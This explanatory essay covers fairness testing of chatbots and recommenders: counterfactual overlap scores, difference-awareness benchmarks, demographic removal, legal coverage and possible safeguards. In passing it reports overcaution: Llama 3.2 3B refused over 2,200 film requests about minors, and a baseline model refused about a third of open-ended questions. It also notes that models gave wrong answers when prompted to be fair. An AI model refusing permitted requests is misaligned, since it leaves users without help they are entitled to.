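Suppose a chatbot names five universities for a student who doesn't mention race and five for one who says she is Black, and three appear on both lists. The two lists contain seven different universities, so the overlap score is 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. Replacing just one university in one of two identical lists of five lowers the score from 1 to 0.67.

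Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, used tests of this kind on eight models and 12 datasets, covering nine areas from medicine to news summaries. For films, they asked for ten recommendations based on the tastes of each of 400 users of the rating site MovieLens, with and without a label giving age group, ethnicity and gender. For hiring, they paired 500 anonymised CVs with job adverts and counted how often adding a gender and ethnicity reversed the model's decision. The film results below are for requests based on recently watched films. The third column converts the average overlap into a rough number of shared films.

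| Model | Overlap of film lists | Films in common, out of ten | Hiring decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 6.5 | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.50 | 6.7 | 10.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.42 | 5.9 | 11.2% |
| o4-mini | 0.23 | 3.8 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.30 | 4.6 | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.37 | 5.4 | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.04 | 0.8 | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 1.7 | 19.3% |

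A model's result in one area did not reliably predict its result in another. For example, o4-mini was among the steadiest models in hiring, but its film lists changed a lot.

HALF also combines all the results into one score out of 100, giving areas such as medicine and hiring three times the weight of news summaries. Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 60.7 and Llama 3.1 8B last with 41.6. These scores only rank the eight models against each other, so adding a much worse model would raise the others' scores without making them fairer. The paper's unweighted averages don't match the scores printed beside them. Recalculating the averages from those scores gives almost the same order as the weighted ranking, so the weights matter less than the paper suggests.

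The film test has no baseline for how much a list changes when identity stays the same. Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026) provide a rough one in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, using a version of Llama 3 8B that they trained to recommend films. Adding the user's gender gave an overlap of 0.83 with the original list, while rewording the request gave 0.75. The two figures come from slightly different versions of the model, but adding gender seems to have changed the list no more than rewording did. Some of the changes in HALF may likewise have had little to do with identity.

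### What each score rewards

An overlap score penalises every change, including changes people want. Labelling a user as a child changed GPT-4.1's film lists more than labelling them as an adult (an overlap of 0.44 against 0.57). Most parents would presumably welcome that difference. Llama 3.2 3B scored close to zero largely because it refused more than 2,200 requests, nearly all of them about minors, and an empty list overlaps with no other list.

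The score also takes the generic answer as the ideal. For both GPT-4.1 and Claude, the label "female" changed the list more than "male" did, so the generic list was closer to what these models recommended to men. A developer could improve the score by giving women the generic list.

A model can look fair because it performs similarly badly for every group. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights, Llama 3.2 3B scored about 15 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 59 to 68 for Claude. But Llama's accuracy varied less between groups, so it scored 0.78 for fairness, compared with 0.28 for Claude.

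Rewarding answers that match the user's group has the opposite problem. Suppose 100 Black students mention their race when they ask for five university recommendations. Forty want an adapted list that replaces two of the five universities with historically Black colleges, and 60 prefer the generic list.

| System | Average overlap with generic list | Students offered a historically Black college | Students who get the list they prefer |
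|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores race | 1.00 | 0% | 60% |
| Always adapts to race | 0.43 | 100% | 40% |
| Asks each student first | 0.77 | 40% | 100% |

An auditor who rewarded overlap would choose the first system, and one who rewarded a match with the group would choose the second. The third is best if students answer accurately, but it gets a middling score on both measures.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* tries to avoid this by deciding in advance which questions call for different treatment. Each of its eight tests has 2,000 questions, and the groups differ in a relevant way in only half of them. Some questions are about facts, such as whether women are overrepresented in an occupation. Others are about values, such as whether it does more harm to call Muslims terrorists than to call girls terrorists.

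The researchers calculate two scores:

difference awareness = A ÷ all questions where the groups differ

contextual awareness = A ÷ (A + F)

*A* is the number of differences the model correctly identifies, and *F* is the number of times it treats groups differently when it shouldn't. If a model identifies 60 of 100 real differences and treats groups differently in 20 of 100 cases where it shouldn't, it scores 0.60 for difference awareness and 0.75 for contextual awareness. Guessing scores about 0.33 on both. A model that never treats groups differently scores zero for difference awareness.

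The researchers examined 37 earlier fairness tests and found that 32 reward models for treating groups the same. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on the earlier tests that the researchers used for comparison, but rarely above 0.75 on the new tests. Among the ten models tested in late 2024, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness.

Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered their difference awareness. One model gave the correct answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but answered that neither sex was when the prompt asked it to be fair. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to report differences where there were none.

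The questions are multiple choice and ask about groups in general, not about the person asking. They leave out medical reasons, which are among the clearest for treating people differently. The questions about values also depend on the researchers' own judgments, so someone who opposes affirmative action would mark some answers differently.

### Removing identity from recommenders

If identity shouldn't affect an answer, a developer can try to remove it from the system's internal representation of the user, as Yan and colleagues did with chatbots. Researchers have often tried this with conventional recommenders. Typically, a second model predicts users' gender from the recommender's internal numbers, and the developer trains the recommender to make those predictions fail. Researchers measure how much identity information remains with a score called AUC. For gender, this is the probability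 that the second model rates a random woman as more likely to be female than it rates a random man. A score of 0.5 means the predictions are no better than chance, and 1 means the model ranks every woman above every man.

Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026), in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, tested whether fair model representations lead to fairer recommendations, which they define as similar recommendations for different groups. They used artificial data and data from about 6,000 MovieLens users. They also tried to guess users' gender and age from the 40 films recommended to each user.

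Removing demographic information made recommendations more alike across groups, but the internal score was a poor measure of how much. On the MovieLens data, recommendations revealed almost nothing about gender or age while the internal AUC was still around 0.6. Two methods with the same internal score could leave different gaps between groups' recommendations. The internal score only sets an upper limit on those gaps, because a recommender need not use everything it represents. Once the recommendations are alike, removing more information is likely to make them less accurate for no benefit.

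Even a recommender with no demographic information can give groups different lists. Suppose it recommends each person the most popular films they haven't seen. Men and women will get different suggestions if they have seen different films.

Vassøy and colleagues point out that removing demographic information makes most sense when the data exaggerate how much groups' preferences differ. They give the example of careers, where old records may reflect jobs that used to be mostly male or female. But if women's film ratings simply reflect what they enjoy, removing gender information could make their recommendations worse.

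Another approach is to balance the training data. When Goksu and colleagues used equal numbers of training examples from men and women, the share of users whose next film appeared among ten recommendations fell from 12.5% to 11.3%. The gap between men and women rose from 0.45 to 1.21 percentage points. Balancing by age barely changed the overall share and reduced the gap between age groups from 0.69 to 0.38 points. But with 1,375 women and 3,620 men, chance could easily produce a gap of one point, and the researchers trained each version only once. The results therefore don't show whether balancing narrows or widens these gaps.

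Prabhune and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give equally informative answers to matched requests, such as one from "a boy" and one from "a girl". This made its answers on jobs and investments more consistent. However, a model could also be consistent by giving everyone the same poor suggestions.

### What the law covers

A counterfactual test shows whether identity changed an answer, but whether the change was illegal also depends on who gave the answer, what it was about and what happened as a result. The main laws are at least several years old, but American and European authorities began revising some of the detailed rules in 2025, so it is worth checking the current text before relying on a particular rule or date. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes American consumer protection as a complex web of state and federal law, which makes it hard to tell which harms from AI it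 covers.

The US Fair Housing Act bans discrimination by race, sex, religion and several other traits in selling, renting and advertising homes. It also forbids estate agents from steering clients towards neighbourhoods because of their race. A chatbot that recommends mostly Black neighbourhoods to Black users does something similar, but it is not an estate agent, and its answer is not necessarily an advertisement. Wang and colleagues think it is unclear how the law applies, and expect the question to become more urgent if companies connect chatbots to advertising.

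The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination by lenders. Regulation B, which implements it, also covers businesses that regularly refer people to lenders. A company that earns a commission when its chatbot sends someone to a card issuer looks more like such a business than a company whose chatbot only names five cards. It is therefore uncertain whether the Act would cover differences like those in Gemini's card suggestions, even if gender caused them.

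Indirect discrimination has become harder to challenge through American regulators. In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to claims of indirect discrimination, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing them from its credit rules. A 2015 Supreme Court decision still allows these claims under the Fair Housing Act.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to chatbots that use personal data, including free ones. It prohibits the use of data revealing race, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The prohibition does not list age or gender. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that it can cover data that reveal the listed traits indirectly, so a company can't necessarily avoid it by inferring a user's sexual orientation instead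 of asking. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, but a list of recommended universities that the user can ignore would rarely count as such a decision.

The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using sensitive data to target advertisements. It also requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't use profiling, which in effect gives users a right to a generic answer. The European Commission designates these services individually, so the duty doesn't automatically apply to every popular chatbot.

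Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned using biometric data, such as voice recordings, to infer someone's race, religion or sexual orientation. It also bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty in ways that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The Act sets stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide university admissions. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December 2027.

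| Rule | Does it cover a chatbot's unpaid suggestion? |
|---|---|
| Fair Housing Act | Untested |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Untested, but more likely if the company earns money from referrals |
| GDPR rules on sensitive data | Yes, if the system uses such data about the user |
| Digital Services Act, advertising | No, unless the suggestion is an advertisement |
| Digital Services Act, option without profiling | Only for designated services, and unclear for generated answers |
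| AI Act, banned practices | Yes, if the system meets the strict definitions |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Generally not, if the system only gives informal advice |

Companies can be liable for a chatbot's free advice on other grounds. Prabhune and colleagues cite a Canadian case in which a tribunal held a company responsible for its chatbot's false statement. That case was about accuracy, so it doesn't show how a court would treat two accurate answers that differ by race.

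ITIF, an American technology think tank, argues in *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026) that policymakers should strengthen transparency, accountability and user control instead of constraining personalisation. How well this would work depends partly on whether developers can give users meaningful control.

### Adapting only on request

The simplest safeguard is to use identity only when the user asks. Prabhune and colleagues recommend this for cultural adaptation, such as diets that follow religious rules. This safeguard would prevent many unwanted guesses, including those based on a name or hobby.

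However, people who need different advice, such as a pregnant woman asking about an acne drug, don't always know to ask for it. The rule therefore needs an exception for facts that affect safety. It is also unclear what counts as a request, since "I am Black" could be an instruction or just background.

Standing instructions don't fully solve this. Of the 1,200 people who wrote one for Wang and colleagues, 34 always wanted personalisation and seven never did. Some wanted it only at certain times of day. Others wanted it only for "subjective" questions (6%) or "non-serious" ones (4%), so a chatbot would still have to decide which questions were serious.

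### Saying when identity was used

A chatbot could add a note such as "I used your age to choose these funds". The software that inserts memories into the prompt would have to supply this information, since models' own reports are unreliable. A log can record that the user's age was in the prompt, but not whether it changed the answer. To check, the system could generate a second answer without the age and compare the two, though it might need several of each to rule out random variation.

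The stock-ranking experiment suggests that such notes would do little to protect people from persuasion. A note is more useful if people can also remove the detail and get a new answer.

### Showing the generic answer too

Showing both answers would let users judge the difference for themselves, as the autistic adults in Wohn and colleagues' study did when they compared two sets of advice. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* describes a similar approach in translation. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" doesn't give the doctor's gender, so Google Translate has offered both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" and let the user choose.

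Two answers take longer to read and cost more to generate, which may be worthwhile for a pension but not for a dinner recipe. Users might also mistake the generic answer for a neutral one. A label such as "without using your age" would be more accurate than "standard advice".

### Limiting attributes by type of question

A developer could decide in advance which personal details a system may use for each kind of question, such as allowing gender for haircuts but not for credit cards, and age for medicine but not for arithmetic. This fits Wang and colleagues' survey, in which participants wanted personalisation for 56.5% of travel questions and 52.6% of employment questions, but only 31.1% of legal and 29.7% of technology questions. These figures cover all kinds of personalisation, so they don't show which attributes people would allow.

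The system would then have to recognise which kind of question it was facing. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B to judge whether a question calls for recognising group differences. Accuracy rose from 39.0% to 68.8% overall, and from 11.3% to 72.6% on questions where groups should get equal treatment. If the questions were split evenly between the two kinds, as in the tests they come from, accuracy on the other kind would have fallen from about 67% to 65%, and the model would mainly have learned to stop finding differences where there were none.

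Training for accuracy alone also made the model's explanations more harmful, for example by adding problematic assumptions about groups. Pan and colleagues found the explanations that had become worse and trained the model on repaired versions, which reduced these cases by 72.6%. On 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education, the share of responses that handled group differences appropriately rose from 39.8% to 77.5%, and refusals fell from 34.3% to 3.0%. More than a fifth of the responses were still inappropriate, which would be a high error rate for medical advice.

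A rule can also be too broad. If it blocked the use of gender in all medical questions, a chatbot could miss a woman's heart attack. A ban on using race, however, could be too narrow, because it would not stop a model from responding to dialect or to the topics of earlier conversations.

### Auditing real accounts

All these safeguards could work in a laboratory and fail in use, so someone has to check the answers people actually receive. The field study of ChatGPT and Gemini showed that tests with artificial users had given a greatly exaggerated picture of the same models.

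Such audits are slow and limited. Wang and colleagues paid their participants $12 an hour and asked few questions because people in a pilot dropped out when the list was longer. They also withheld most of the original answers because these often contained personal details, so other researchers can't fully check them. A company could audit far more accounts, but it usually doesn't know its users' race, and guessing it from their names would introduce errors and raise privacy problems. Under strict conditions, the EU AI Act allows the use of sensitive data to detect bias in high-risk systems.

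An audit could combine the strengths of both methods. With users' consent, researchers could ask each question from a real account, then ask it again after removing race or gender from the stored information. They would need to ask both versions repeatedly to measure random variation in the answers. This would test the effect of that information while keeping the user's real history, although old conversations could still hint at the removed identity.
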